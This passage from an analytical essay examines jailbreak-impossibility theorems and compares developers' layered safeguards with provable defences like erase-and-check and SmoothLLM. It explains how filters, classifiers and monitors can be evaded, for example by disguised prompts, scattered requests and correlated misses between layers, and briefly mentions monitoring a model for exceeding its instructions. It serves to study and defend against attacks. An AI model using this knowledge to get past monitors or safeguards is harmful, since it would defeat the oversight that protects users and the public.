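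The filter must also let ordinary users through, since otherwise it could simply reject everything. Let $G$ be a source of innocent prompts that is varied enough not to keep producing the same few. For any such $G$, the theorem establishes that there is a model $M'$ and a second source of prompts, $G'$, which is about as fast as $G$. Prompts from $G'$ make $M'$ produce harmful output, and no filter that runs significantly faster than $M'$ can distinguish them from the innocent ones. In cryptography, this means that for every such filter $F$

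$$\big|\Pr_{x\sim G}[F \text{ passes } x] - \Pr_{x\sim G'}[F \text{ passes } x]\big| \approx 0.$$

This is a much stronger claim than saying the filter must miss something. A filter that passes 99% of innocent prompts must also pass about 99% of the harmful ones from $G'$. If the developer tightens it until it blocks half of those harmful prompts, it will also block half of the innocent ones.

The theorem depends on two unproved assumptions that cryptographers commonly make. The first is that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make, but nobody can solve them without doing a set amount of computation. Rivest and colleagues proposed the first one in 1996, using a long calculation that people believe has no shortcut because each step needs the result of the one before. The second assumption is that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much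 of modern cryptography depends on them. The proof combines the two so that a prompt's harmful meaning emerges only after a computation that the model has time to finish and the filter does not.

The theorem establishes that there is some model that no low-compute filter can guard, and the researchers construct that model for the purpose. It does not establish this for Claude or GPT-5.6. In the earlier preprint, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) concede that the model may behave in a contrived way. In the conference version, Ball and colleagues reply that an outside body that cannot inspect a model needs a filter that works whatever is inside, so a single counterexample is enough. That is a good reply to a regulator who hopes to put a standard filter in front of every company's model, but it has less force against a developer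 who filters its own model and has some idea how that model behaves.

The theorem does not go as far as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025), which said that any safety system with fewer computational resources than its model will always have vulnerabilities. But contrived weaknesses sometimes turn out to be real. The preprint gives the example of a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts (programs that run on a blockchain) that people had regarded as a theoretical edge case until a thief used it in 2016 to take more than $60 million. Ordinary models also have abilities that small filters lack. The Berkeley experiments with encoded requests showed the same kind of gap between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with no special construction.

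The second theorem of Ball and colleagues covers filters that check the model's answer instead of the prompt, even filters that run for longer than the model. For every model and prompt, there is another model with a similar running time, and a measure of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the second model's harmful outputs from the first model's outputs. However, the measure of harm may require far more computation than the model or the filter can perform. One can think of it as what eventually happens in the world. The researchers acknowledge that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise, which would include slurs. Their example of harm that is harder to recognise is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly steering a company away from certain clients. A misleading statistic may also be hard to catch, because checking it can take much longer than writing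 it.

They also considered filters that rewrite prompts before passing them on, and found a link with watermarking, the practice of hiding a detectable signal in generated text. If a watermark can survive a certain class of edits, then a harmful prompt can survive a filter that makes only those edits. Progress in watermarking would therefore strengthen the case against these filters.

Two further results in the preprint do not require the filter to be faster than the model. They apply to any filter that runs in polynomial time, the usual theoretical standard for practical computation. But they assume that the model cooperates with the attacker, in one case by sharing a secret key, so they describe a deliberate back door better than a jailbreak.

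All these theorems concern filters that stand outside the model. A classifier that reads the model's internal activations differs because it can use the results of the model's computation without repeating it. The experiments on how models represent refusal suggest that those activations often mark a request as harmful even when the model answers it. Ball and colleagues similarly think governments should have access to a model's parameters when they audit it. The researchers see less promise in a larger outside filter. If it matched the model's abilities, somebody would have to make the filter itself safe, and they question why anyone who had done that would still want to use the untrusted model.

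### Harmful behaviour that training leaves behind

A model's own training to refuse is also a guardrail, and it has as much computing power as the model because it is part of it. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, argue that this guardrail fails as well, for statistical reasons. They describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

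$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+.$$

$P_-$ is a badly behaved source, $P_+$ is a well-behaved one, and $\alpha$ is the weight of the bad source before the user has typed anything. Safety training makes $\alpha$ very small. But a model adapts to its context, and in a mixture this happens by Bayes' rule. After the text $s$, the odds that the model is drawing on the bad source are

$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\times\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)}.$$

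Text that is much likelier to come from the bad source therefore raises the odds, and each additional sentence of it multiplies them again.

Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million and that each sentence multiplies the odds of the harmful mode by $e$, about 2.72. After $k$ sentences the odds are $e^k/1{,}000{,}000$. They become even when $k$ is the natural logarithm of a million, which is 13.8, or about 14 sentences. After 28 sentences they are more than a million to one in favour of the harmful mode. If better training had cut $\alpha$ a thousandfold, to one in a billion, the attacker would need about 21 sentences to reach even odds, only seven more than before.

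The general theorem has the same form. It assumes that the bad source stays bad after every prompt, with an average behaviour score of at most $\gamma$ on a scale from $-1$ to $1$. It also assumes that each sentence drawn from that source multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\beta}$ on average, however long the text already is. Then some prompt brings the whole model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of $\gamma$, and its length in sentences need be no more than

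$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\epsilon}+\ln 4\right).$$

In the example above, with $\epsilon$ at 0.1, this comes to about 18 sentences. Wolf and colleagues then add the usual defences one at a time. A system prompt that tells the model to behave makes the necessary text longer, roughly in proportion to its own length. Refusals earlier in a conversation also make the attack harder, because they are evidence for the good source. If the developer generates $n$ answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs about $(\ln n)/\beta$ more sentences, which is another seven for a thousand answers in the example. A long enough prompt can overcome all of these defences. A strict cap on prompt length could, in theory, prevent this, which the researchers mention as a silver lining.

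They tested the account on the chat model Llama 2 13B. Nobody knows how to extract the two sources from a real model, so they trained a copy to show the bad behaviour and used it as a stand-in for $P_-$. The behaviours were disagreeableness and hostility to immigration. They estimated from the rate at which the chat model came to resemble the copy that about three sentences would be enough to make the chat model behave badly, and it did so after roughly that many. In the original model, before safety training, $\beta$ was about one-fifth as large. From this, the researchers conjecture that safety training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger once the context points towards it.

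Any probability distribution can be split into two parts, but the theorem applies only if the bad part never improves in response to the context and never becomes hard to tell from the rest. The experiments with stand-ins do not establish that this is true of current models. Training can also weaken the mechanism. The Princeton researchers' recovery training, for example, made Llama 2 much less likely to continue a harmful answer once it had begun, so harmful text in the context became much weaker evidence that more would follow. Vassilev himself considers the assumptions of Wolf and colleagues too strong to be sure they hold in practice.

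The proof is also limited by how it finds its prompt, which is by sampling text from the bad source. The prompt therefore resembles a badly behaved model's writing, and a separate classifier has a good chance of detecting it. The prompts in the filtering theorem are well disguised, but they work on a specially constructed model, so neither theorem provides a disguised jailbreak for an ordinary model.

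Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, reach a similar conclusion by a different statistical argument. They divide every prompt into a concept, such as making a cake, and a query, which is the wording around it. An attacker may change the query but must keep the concept. For a harmful concept, they consider $n$ possible answers, some harmful and some safe. The model assigns a probability to each, so its response to a prompt is a point in a space of $n-1$ dimensions. The prompt counts as a jailbreak if the harmful answers have a combined probability of at least $p$. This threshold should be low, because someone who can keep asking needs only about $1/p$ attempts to get one harmful answer.

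Their main assumption is that safety training makes the harmful answers less likely without removing any of them. They also assume that rewording can move the model's point by a distance of up to $\epsilon$ towards the harmful region. Under these conditions, the attacker can find a jailbreak with probability at least

$$1-\gamma_s\big(1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)\big).$$

$\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $a_\epsilon$ grows with the number of harmful answers and with the attacker's reach $\epsilon$. $\gamma_s$ measures how tightly training has concentrated models in the part of the safe region beyond the attacker's reach. A value of 1 means that models are no denser there than if they were spread evenly over the whole space.

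The theorem is headed "Jailbreak is unavoidable", but its bound weakens as $\gamma_s$ grows. With 1,001 possible answers, 61 of them harmful, $p$ at 5% and $\epsilon$ at 0.05, $1-\Phi(a_\epsilon)$ would be about 0.0012 if the paper's approximate formula for $a_\epsilon$ were exact. The attacker would then succeed at least about 99.9% of the time with $\gamma_s=1$ and at least 88% of the time with $\gamma_s=100$. With $\gamma_s=1{,}000$, the bound would fall below zero and guarantee nothing. Such values are easy to reach in a thousand dimensions, where shrinking a region by half in every direction raises the density inside it by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. Safety training tries to concentrate the distribution in this way, and if it succeeds, the theorem no longer guarantees that a jailbreak exists.

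Su and colleagues seem to accept that safety training can be improved, since they propose a better method. Training usually penalises a model for moving away from its earlier version, even on harmful requests, where that version may be a bad guide. For harmful requests only, they instead penalised the model for moving away from what its earlier version would have written if the request had included an instruction to be ethical. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the average attack success rate over plain requests and ten attack methods fell from 42.0% to 36.95%. Usefulness also fell slightly, from 6.8 to 6.6 on a general test. The model remained easy to jailbreak, and the framework doesn't cover conversations of several turns, but the improvement shows that at least some of the weakness came from a training choice that developers could change.

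### Existence and the cost of discovery

A proof that a bad prompt exists would not show that anybody could find it. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{5000}$ prompts that are 1,000 tokens long. Because that number is finite, no theorem about infinite sets rules out checking them all, but nobody could do so in practice. A machine that had tested a billion billion prompts every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than $10^{36}$.

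There are too many possible prompts for the defender to check them all, or for an attacker to search them all by guessing at random. If one guess in a billion works and each costs a cent, the attacker should expect to spend $10 million to find one that works. That would be adequate protection for many purposes, even though the existence theorem would still be true.

But attackers seldom guess at random. They learn from failures, and how much they learn matters more than how many prompts there are. Suppose only one 1,000-token prompt worked, and the system revealed whether each token was correct. An attacker could then find the tokens one at a time, with at most 100,000 tries for each, or 100 million in all instead of $10^{5000}$. Real systems reveal much less, and they also have many more than one weak point. Still, the example shows why a defender may gain more from limiting what a failed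 attempt reveals than from shrinking the set of bad prompts. UK AISI's testers had this kind of advantage because they got live feedback on the classifiers' labels.

The theorems differ greatly in what they establish about the effort a jailbreak takes. Vassilev's proof gives attackers no recipe, as he points out, so it is compatible with jailbreaks that are arbitrarily hard to find. The same is true of the bound from Su and colleagues, which assumes an attacker who can find the right wording and leaves out how long that takes. Under the filtering theorem, producing a harmful prompt takes about as long as producing an innocent one, but only for the constructed model. Wolf and colleagues come closest to an easy attack on a real system, but the attacker needs a source of suitable text. They acknowledge that the model's own bad component can't be accessed in practice, though somebody with an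 open-weight model can train a substitute, as they did.

So none of these proofs shows that an ordinary commercial model has jailbreaks that are easy to find. The evidence for that comes from red-teaming, and it can change as the safeguards change.

### Fixed rules and changing safeguards

The comparison with Gödel best fits written rules, which the word "guardrail" suggests, because his theorem concerns systems that prove statements from axioms. A learned classifier instead computes a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks a request. It is still a finite program, so Vassilev is right that any limit on all programs applies to it. But his checker accepts a statement only when the statement is true, and real classifiers do not have to meet that standard, as the safety margin in Anthropic's classifiers shows. A guardrail that is allowed to refuse harmless requests can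 catch every harmful one, because it could refuse all requests.

The useful question is then how many harmless requests a developer must refuse in order to block the harmful ones. Vassilev's theorem does not answer this, but the filtering theorem does for its special model, where a filter that blocks a given share of the disguised prompts must block the same share of innocent ones. It is sometimes possible to certify that a classifier misses nothing within a narrow class of changes to the input, and no general impossibility theorem contradicts this.

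Safeguards also change over time, but each new version is another finite program, so if the theorem applies to the old version, it applies to the new one too. In NIST's June 2026 announcement, Vassilev compared this to mathematics, where adding axioms to fill one gap leads to another. An attacker still has to find the new gap before using it, so faster repairs improve protection even if another jailbreak always exists. If attackers take 30 days on average to find a jailbreak and the developer takes three days to notice and repair it, after which the search begins again, some jailbreak is in use for 3 days out of every 33, or 9% of the time. If the developer responds within a day, this falls to about 3%.

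NIST drew a practical conclusion of this sort. Its headline presents the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating a system's security, rather than treating the system as secure once it has passed its checks. Vassilev recommends that red teams search constantly for new adversarial prompts, that developers update the guardrails as soon as they find any, and that organisations prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new exploit require more resources than attackers have. He compares the result with ordinary software, where finding and using previously unknown flaws has often taken the resources of a state. He also notes that people can express the same harmful intent in practically unlimited ways, which is a reason to expect language models to be harder to protect.

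This advice does not really depend on the theorem. The record of successful jailbreaks alone gives developers good reason to monitor and update their models, and judging safeguards by how hard they make an attack is close to Anthropic and OpenAI's case for layered safeguards. Updating also helps more in some cases than in others. If a jailbreak yields instructions for making a weapon, fixing the model the next day does not take them back. A developer can update a model that runs on its own servers, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep the old version, on which the old jailbreak still works.

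## The view that layers of safeguards are enough

OpenAI and Anthropic accept that some jailbreaks will always get through. In July 2026 OpenAI wrote that universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model, and that it designs its safeguards to make finding one take considerable time and effort. Anthropic expects people to find many minor jailbreaks of its models and some harmful narrow ones. It wants its own testers and partners to find and fix the major ones before anyone uses them for harm. By this standard, safeguards work if the remaining jailbreaks are narrow, difficult to develop and quickly detected.

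The argument relies on the claim that someone trying to cause severe harm, such as by making a biological weapon, needs help with many steps and will get stuck along the way. OpenAI therefore worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer than about an attacker who can keep getting answers, and it expects frequent refusals and bans to wear that attacker down. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025), a paper from Anthropic, sets out what a model would have to provide to give a non-expert real help with such a project. The help must be reliable, because a beginner cannot tell good instructions from bad ones. It must also be detailed and cover the great majority of the questions that come up, so a jailbreak that unlocks one answer in ten does little for a beginner.

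### OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions called Sol, Terra and Luna. Sol is the most capable and Luna is the cheapest. Suppose a user asks one of them for help growing a dangerous virus.

Sol itself may refuse a request. OpenAI trained it on real and synthetic examples, some based on scenarios of how people might misuse biology, and tested it without the other layers. On the most severe biology requests, Sol answered safely 94.3% of the time, compared with 95.8% for GPT-5.5. On harmless requests about advanced biology, it avoided needless refusals 98.9% of the time, up from 91.7%. Sol was thus more useful to biologists but slightly easier to misuse, a trade-off that a developer can accept more readily when there are other layers of safeguards.

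If Sol or Terra starts to answer, activation classifiers monitor the network's activations as it generates text. When the pattern suggests that harmful content is coming, the system stops sending text to the user while a separate check examines the content. The system then blocks the answer or resumes sending it. OpenAI has to train these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ. It applies them only to higher-risk uses, and Luna does not have them.

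A two-stage monitor scans every conversation on all three models. The first stage, a fast classifier, determines only whether the text concerns biology and chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, the conversation goes to a slower language model called the safety reasoner. OpenAI trained the reasoner to classify each response using a written taxonomy of threats, and the system blocks responses in the high-risk categories. The monitor is stricter than the model's own training because it also restricts help that has legitimate uses but could assist a weapon maker, such as troubleshooting an experiment with a respiratory virus.

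The remaining layers apply to accounts. When an account crosses a risk threshold in the monitoring systems, OpenAI may review it automatically and sometimes by hand. The company can then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, cut off advanced biology or cybersecurity help, or ban it. Businesses that build products on the model can attach an identifier to each end user's traffic, so OpenAI can act against one person without shutting down the whole product. People can apply for vetted access if the safeguards keep blocking their legitimate work. Verified security researchers and life-science organisations get some answers that the default service withholds, but OpenAI still monitors their use and withholds the highest-risk help.

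OpenAI also measured the two-stage monitor's recall, the share of harmful cases it flags, at 94.8% for biology and 80.6% for cybersecurity. The monitor therefore missed almost one cybersecurity case in five. OpenAI deliberately made the test sets difficult, using borderline or plausibly high-risk cases from real traffic, conversations its investigators particularly wanted the monitor to catch, and synthetic examples of behaviour not yet seen in use. So the monitor probably misses a smaller share of plainly harmful requests. But the figures do not measure resistance to an adaptive attacker, and OpenAI published them without the share of harmless conversations that the monitor blocks.

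OpenAI's newer flagship, released in September 2026, keeps these layers. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the main additions against misuse are stronger refusal training and a stricter refusal boundary for accounts it considers high-risk. The monitors also use more context for those accounts, which should help against users who split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. OpenAI added another monitor to detect signs of the model exceeding its instructions, but this guards mainly against the model's own misbehaviour. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, cheaper models released later that month, use the GPT-5.6 safeguards.

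The stricter safeguards also blocked more harmless requests. SecureBio, an outside tester, used one set of biology requests that a model should refuse and another that it should answer. With its safeguards on, Astra refused 82.9% of the first set, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but the share of harmless requests it refused rose from 1% to 4.7%. Two days before the release, OpenAI had warned users in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, and that it expected more friction at launch than it ultimately intended.

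### Classifiers trained on written rules

Anthropic has published more than OpenAI about how it builds its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that covers prohibited content, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals, and permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry. A language model without safety training then wrote requests and answers of each kind. The researchers varied these by translating them, rephrasing them and adding known jailbreak techniques, and had a model invent new attacks. They trained two classifiers on this material. The input classifier reads what the user sends. The output classifier reads the answer as the model generates it and estimates, after every token, whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate crosses a threshold, the answer is cut off.

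In a test of a prototype, 405 people were invited to attack it, with a reward of up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. After an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody had obtained all ten answers in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One participant seemed to have done so, but only because a fault in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

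The prototype refused too many harmless requests for practical use. The researchers then trained a lighter version to block chemical-weapons content. In automated tests, the model with these classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts held out of the training data, while the model alone refused 14%. The classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary traffic and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. These results are encouraging, but the bounty tested only the strict prototype, so neither version was shown to be both convenient for users and resistant to thousands of hours of human attack.

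*SoK* recommends measuring three things together: how many attacks a guardrail stops, how much computation it needs and how many harmless requests it blocks. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, did this for four versions of Anthropic's system. Attackers had got past the earlier classifiers by scattering a harmful request through harmless text, or by having the model disguise its answer so that it made sense only alongside the question. The researchers therefore built an exchange classifier, which reads the question and answer together. It was more robust but needed 50% more computation.

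They reduced the computation needed by screening every exchange with a lightweight classifier and sending only suspicious ones to the more demanding classifier. A false alarm at the first stage uses some extra computation but does not lead to a refusal, so the first classifier can be overcautious. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a formula that computes a weighted sum of the guarded model's internal activations. The model has already computed those activations, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model, the researchers estimated that a probe would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about eight billion for a small separate classifier. A probe is also not the kind of outside filter that the filtering theorem covers.

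| System | Computing cost (older system = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Red-team queries | Production traffic refused |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Older input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two-stage system with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues measured the final version's refusal rate in December 2025 by running it in the background on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage. At ten million requests a day, a refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 5,000 refusals. If one request in 100,000 were harmful, there would be 100 harmful requests a day, so even at this low refusal rate, at least 98% of refusals would fall on harmless requests.

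The reduction in computation is large and easy to verify, but the evidence on robustness is weaker. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found one high-risk vulnerability, meaning an attack that drew sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight target questions. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, but the researchers reserved that term for attacks that drew such answers to all eight. One discovery in 198,000 queries gives a rate of about 0.005 per thousand, with a rough 95% confidence interval that runs up to 0.028, above the 0.019 measured for the oldest system. The guarded model, the questions and the payments also changed between some of the rounds. The final version may well be the most robust of the four, but these numbers alone are not enough to show it. Experts outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system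 without the probe, though they needed automated tools and a great deal of effort.

Some jailbreaks may be of limited use even when they succeed, because having to decode a disguised question and disguise the answer makes a model worse at the task. Two attacks of this type lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a test of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% and 49%. But developers cannot count on this loss of ability. When OpenAI turned off blocking to test its best automated jailbreak on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak.

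### The safety margin

A classifier that blocks at a lower score is harder to fool but stops more harmless requests. Suppose a harmful request normally scores 0.8, and rewording it brings the score down to 0.5. A classifier that blocks everything above 0.6 would let the reworded request through. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would block it, along with every harmless request that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Anthropic's safety margin consists of harmless requests like these. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Claude Fable 5 than for any earlier model, knowing that this would frustrate users. To reduce the frustration, it sent blocked requests to a less capable Claude model so that users still got an answer.

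The margin at first covered nearly all of biology. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. In August the company announced that it had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier on new data. In its tests, this cut the number of biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 could now help far more often with lab results, symptoms and coursework. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so professional biologists could not use Fable 5 for research or drug development. For these users Anthropic, like OpenAI, relies on vetted access.

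Moving the threshold only reduces false alarms by letting more harm through, or the reverse, whereas better rules and training data can reduce false alarms without letting more harm through. Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests. But it gave no figures for how well the classifier resists jailbreaks now that the margin is narrower, so outsiders cannot tell how much protection, if any, the change removed.

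### How the misses combine

If each of two layers misses 10% of attacks and the misses are unrelated, 1% of attacks get through both. If half of what passes the first layer also passes the second, 5% get through. The general rule is

$$P(\text{both miss}) = P(A\text{ misses}) \times P(B\text{ misses} \mid A\text{ misses}).$$

The last term is the second layer's miss rate on attacks that have already defeated the first. Testing each layer separately does not measure this rate.

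OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that two checks can miss many of the same cases. The company reports its monitor's recall for prompts, for generated responses, and overall. In biology, the monitor missed 12.3% of prompts and 10.3% of responses. If these misses were independent, and if the overall figure counts a case as caught when either check flags it, the monitor should have missed about 1.3% of cases overall. It missed 5.2%, about half the miss rate of the response check alone. In cybersecurity, it missed 25.1% of prompts and 20.2% of responses, which would give 5.1% overall if the misses were independent. The actual figure was 19.4%, nearly four times as high, so the prompt check caught almost nothing that the response check had missed. This reading is tentative because OpenAI does not spell out how it calculated the overall figure. Some overlap is also to be expected because both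 checks belong to the same monitor.

Developers know about this problem and try to make their layers fail on different attacks. OpenAI trains the model's refusals in biology separately from its classifiers for this reason. Cunningham and colleagues compared classifiers on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier red-teaming. The probe's scores were less correlated with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores were with each other. Combining the probe with the larger of these two classifiers stopped more attacks than any other pairing. This is good evidence that varied layers help, although a lower correlation does not make the layers independent.

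A layer's miss rate also depends on who is attacking. GPT-5.6 Sol responded safely to 94.3% of the most severe requests in its standard biology test, a miss rate of 5.7%. OpenAI later tested it on severe biology requests that automated attackers had written to jailbreak earlier GPT models. Sol refused only 10.3% of these, a miss rate of 89.7%. We can infer little about ordinary users from the second rate, because the requests were designed to beat models like Sol, but it is a much better guide to what a skilled attacker could do. Astra refused 98.2% of the same requests. Half of them came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training, which suggests that Astra had learned to resist more than the attacks it was trained on.

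The strongest part of the developers' case is that a monitor that is quite poor at stopping a single answer can be very good at stopping a long project. The cybersecurity monitor has a recall of 80.6%. If each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of five attempts goes undetected is $1-0.806^5$, or about 66%. But the chance that ten steps in a row go undetected is $0.194^{10}$, or about one in 13 million.

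This assumes that the attacker gets one try at each step. Someone who can repeat a step until it works needs about five tries per step, or 52 for all ten, and the monitor will flag about 42 of them. Blocking alone would only slow this person down, so the protection depends on what OpenAI does about an account with 42 flags and how hard it is to open another.

A universal jailbreak breaks the independence assumption. If a technique defeats the monitor at one step by exploiting a weakness in it, the same technique will probably work at the next step. Suppose one attacker in a thousand has a technique that always works. A randomly chosen attacker then has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing all ten steps, about 13,000 times the figure for independent attempts. Nearly all the remaining risk comes from that one attacker, so it makes sense that OpenAI spent over 700,000 GPU hours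 searching for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

A person who wants a false news article needs only one success. At the same miss rate, five attempts would give a 66% chance of getting it. Someone who wanted many articles would not need a chain of successes either. A thousand attempts would yield about 194 articles, and the failed attempts would not affect the successful ones. Much of the case for layers rests on the argument that severe harm takes many steps, but that argument offers little reassurance about false news articles.

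### Which harms the layers cover

Even that calculation overstates the protection for GPT-5.6, because the monitor would not normally examine the article. Its topical classifier looks for biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. A fabricated story about an election concerns none of these, so it would not reach the safety reasoner. The account thresholds and vetted-access programmes that OpenAI describes for GPT-5.6 apply to the same three areas.

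That leaves the model's own refusal training, which covers a wider range of harms. OpenAI reports test results for violent and nonviolent illicit behaviour, extremism, hate, self-harm, gore, sexual content and sexual content involving minors. Misinformation is not listed, although some deception, such as fraud, might count as nonviolent illicit behaviour. OpenAI also measures how often the model makes factual errors, but these are mistakes in answers to people who want the truth. For Astra, OpenAI tested resistance to a fixed set of jailbreaks in biology, violence and cybersecurity.

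Anthropic's evidence is similarly narrow. The bounties run by Sharma and colleagues and by Cunningham and colleagues covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the safety margins Anthropic describes for Fable 5 cover cybersecurity and biology.

The published evidence therefore supports the objection that most of these safeguards have nothing to do with misinformation. The companies may have others. OpenAI's usage policies apply to all its services, and it has extra protections for users who may be under 18, so it does intervene outside weapons and cyberattacks. But in these documents neither company gives a recall figure, a bounty result or a false-refusal rate for misinformation, and success at blocking weapons questions doesn't show how well their safeguards handle misinformation.

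Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale rates a jailbreak by how far it takes the user beyond existing tools, how many harmful tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily others can obtain it. A jailbreak that produced a false article would score low on the first criterion, since much weaker models can write one.

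Developers could try to extend the same methods to false claims. A constitution is a list of rules, and Sharma and colleagues chose this approach partly because they could quickly rewrite the rules for new threats. But OpenAI's monitor is practical to run because a lightweight classifier filters out most conversations by topic before they reach the safety reasoner, which uses more computation. False claims can be about any topic, so they can't be filtered this way. The safety margin would be even harder to transfer. Anthropic could block nearly all of biology for a while because most people rarely ask about it and those who do could use another model. A margin wide enough to catch most false stories about an election would also catch much of the ordinary reporting on it.

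## The view that safety should be proved: certificates and bounds

Tests of layered safeguards cover only attacks that somebody tried, and supporters of formal guarantees also want protection against attacks not yet invented.

Part of their case comes from experience. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, point out that newer attacks have repeatedly broken defences supported only by good test results, in both image recognition and language models. Failed attacks can also make a defence look safer than it is. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, explain that a defence that randomly changes its input can stop an attacker's search program from making progress even though successful attacks still exist.

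The rest of the case is a comparison with other dangerous technology. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which gave the research programme its name, notes that critical infrastructure must meet strict safety standards and that some AI systems may soon be at least as safety-critical. It argues that developers should have to demonstrate that their systems are safe above some threshold of risk or capability.

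### Erase-and-check

Two defences from autumn 2023 started this line of work for jailbreaks. One of them, erase-and-check by Kumar and colleagues, uses a filter that labels a prompt as harmful or safe. Suppose the filter flags a request $P$, but an attacker finds an ending $\alpha$ that makes the filter pass the longer text $P+\alpha$. Erase-and-check runs the filter on the whole text, then on the text without its last token, then without its last two, and so on, removing up to $d$ tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter flags any of these versions. If the ending has no more than $d$ tokens, one of the versions is exactly $P$, which the filter flags, so erase-and-check rejects the prompt whichever tokens the attacker chose.

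If 1 stands for "flagged" and 0 for "passed", the theorem for a set of harmful prompts $\mathcal{H}$ is

$$\mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{erase-and-check}(P+\alpha)] \ge \mathbb{E}_{P\sim\mathcal{H}}[\text{filter}(P)] \quad \text{for all } |\alpha|\le d.$$

Erase-and-check catches at least as large a share of attacked prompts as the filter alone catches of the same prompts before the attack. The researchers could therefore certify the defence by testing the filter on harmful prompts with no attack added. With Llama 2 as the filter, the certified rate was 92% on 520 harmful prompts. With DistilBERT, a much smaller model they trained for the task, it was 100% on 120 prompts. By the rule of three, catching all 120 is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.5% on similar prompts.

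The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a 100-token prompt, guarding against an added ending of up to 20 tokens takes 21 checks, one for the full prompt and one for each shortened version. If the attacker may insert a block anywhere, the procedure has to check the prompt with each possible block deleted, and if the added tokens may be scattered, with each possible combination of tokens deleted.

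| Added text that the certificate covers | Checks for a 100-token prompt |
|---|---:|
| An ending of up to 20 tokens | 21 |
| One block of up to 20 tokens, anywhere | 1,811 |
| Up to 3 tokens, scattered anywhere | 166,751 |
| Up to 6 tokens, scattered anywhere | about 1.27 billion |

On the researchers' own safe prompts, the DistilBERT version took 0.01 seconds per prompt with no erasing and 28 seconds when it erased up to six scattered tokens. More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. With Llama 2 as the filter and endings of up to 20 tokens, 97% of safe prompts got through. That share fell faster when the procedure looked for blocks anywhere in the prompt. DistilBERT held up better, probably because its training included fragments of safe prompts.

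The proof works only if deleting tokens recovers a request that the filter already flags. Suppose the filter flags "Write a news report saying that the vote was rigged". If an attacker expresses the same idea in other words, no deletion can recover the original sentence, so the defence depends on whether the filter recognises the new wording. The certificate does not cover even a single replaced word, because erasing the new word does not restore the old one.

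Context can cause erase-and-check to reject harmless requests and miss harmful ones. If a teacher adds "and then give the evidence against each claim", the request becomes one for a rebuttal, but erase-and-check must still reject it because it contains the flagged sentence. A message such as "now do the same for the other candidate" may be harmful only because of what came earlier in the conversation, and the theorem gives no guarantee if the filter sees that message alone and passes it.

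### Voting over altered copies

*SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) relies on the fact that computer-optimised attack text usually stops working when a small share of its characters is changed. It makes $N$ copies of a prompt, randomly changes $q$ per cent of the characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as a jailbreak or not, and the system returns one of the responses with the majority label.

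If each altered copy has a probability $r$ of defeating the attack, the defence succeeds with probability

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}r^{t}(1-r)^{N-t}.$$

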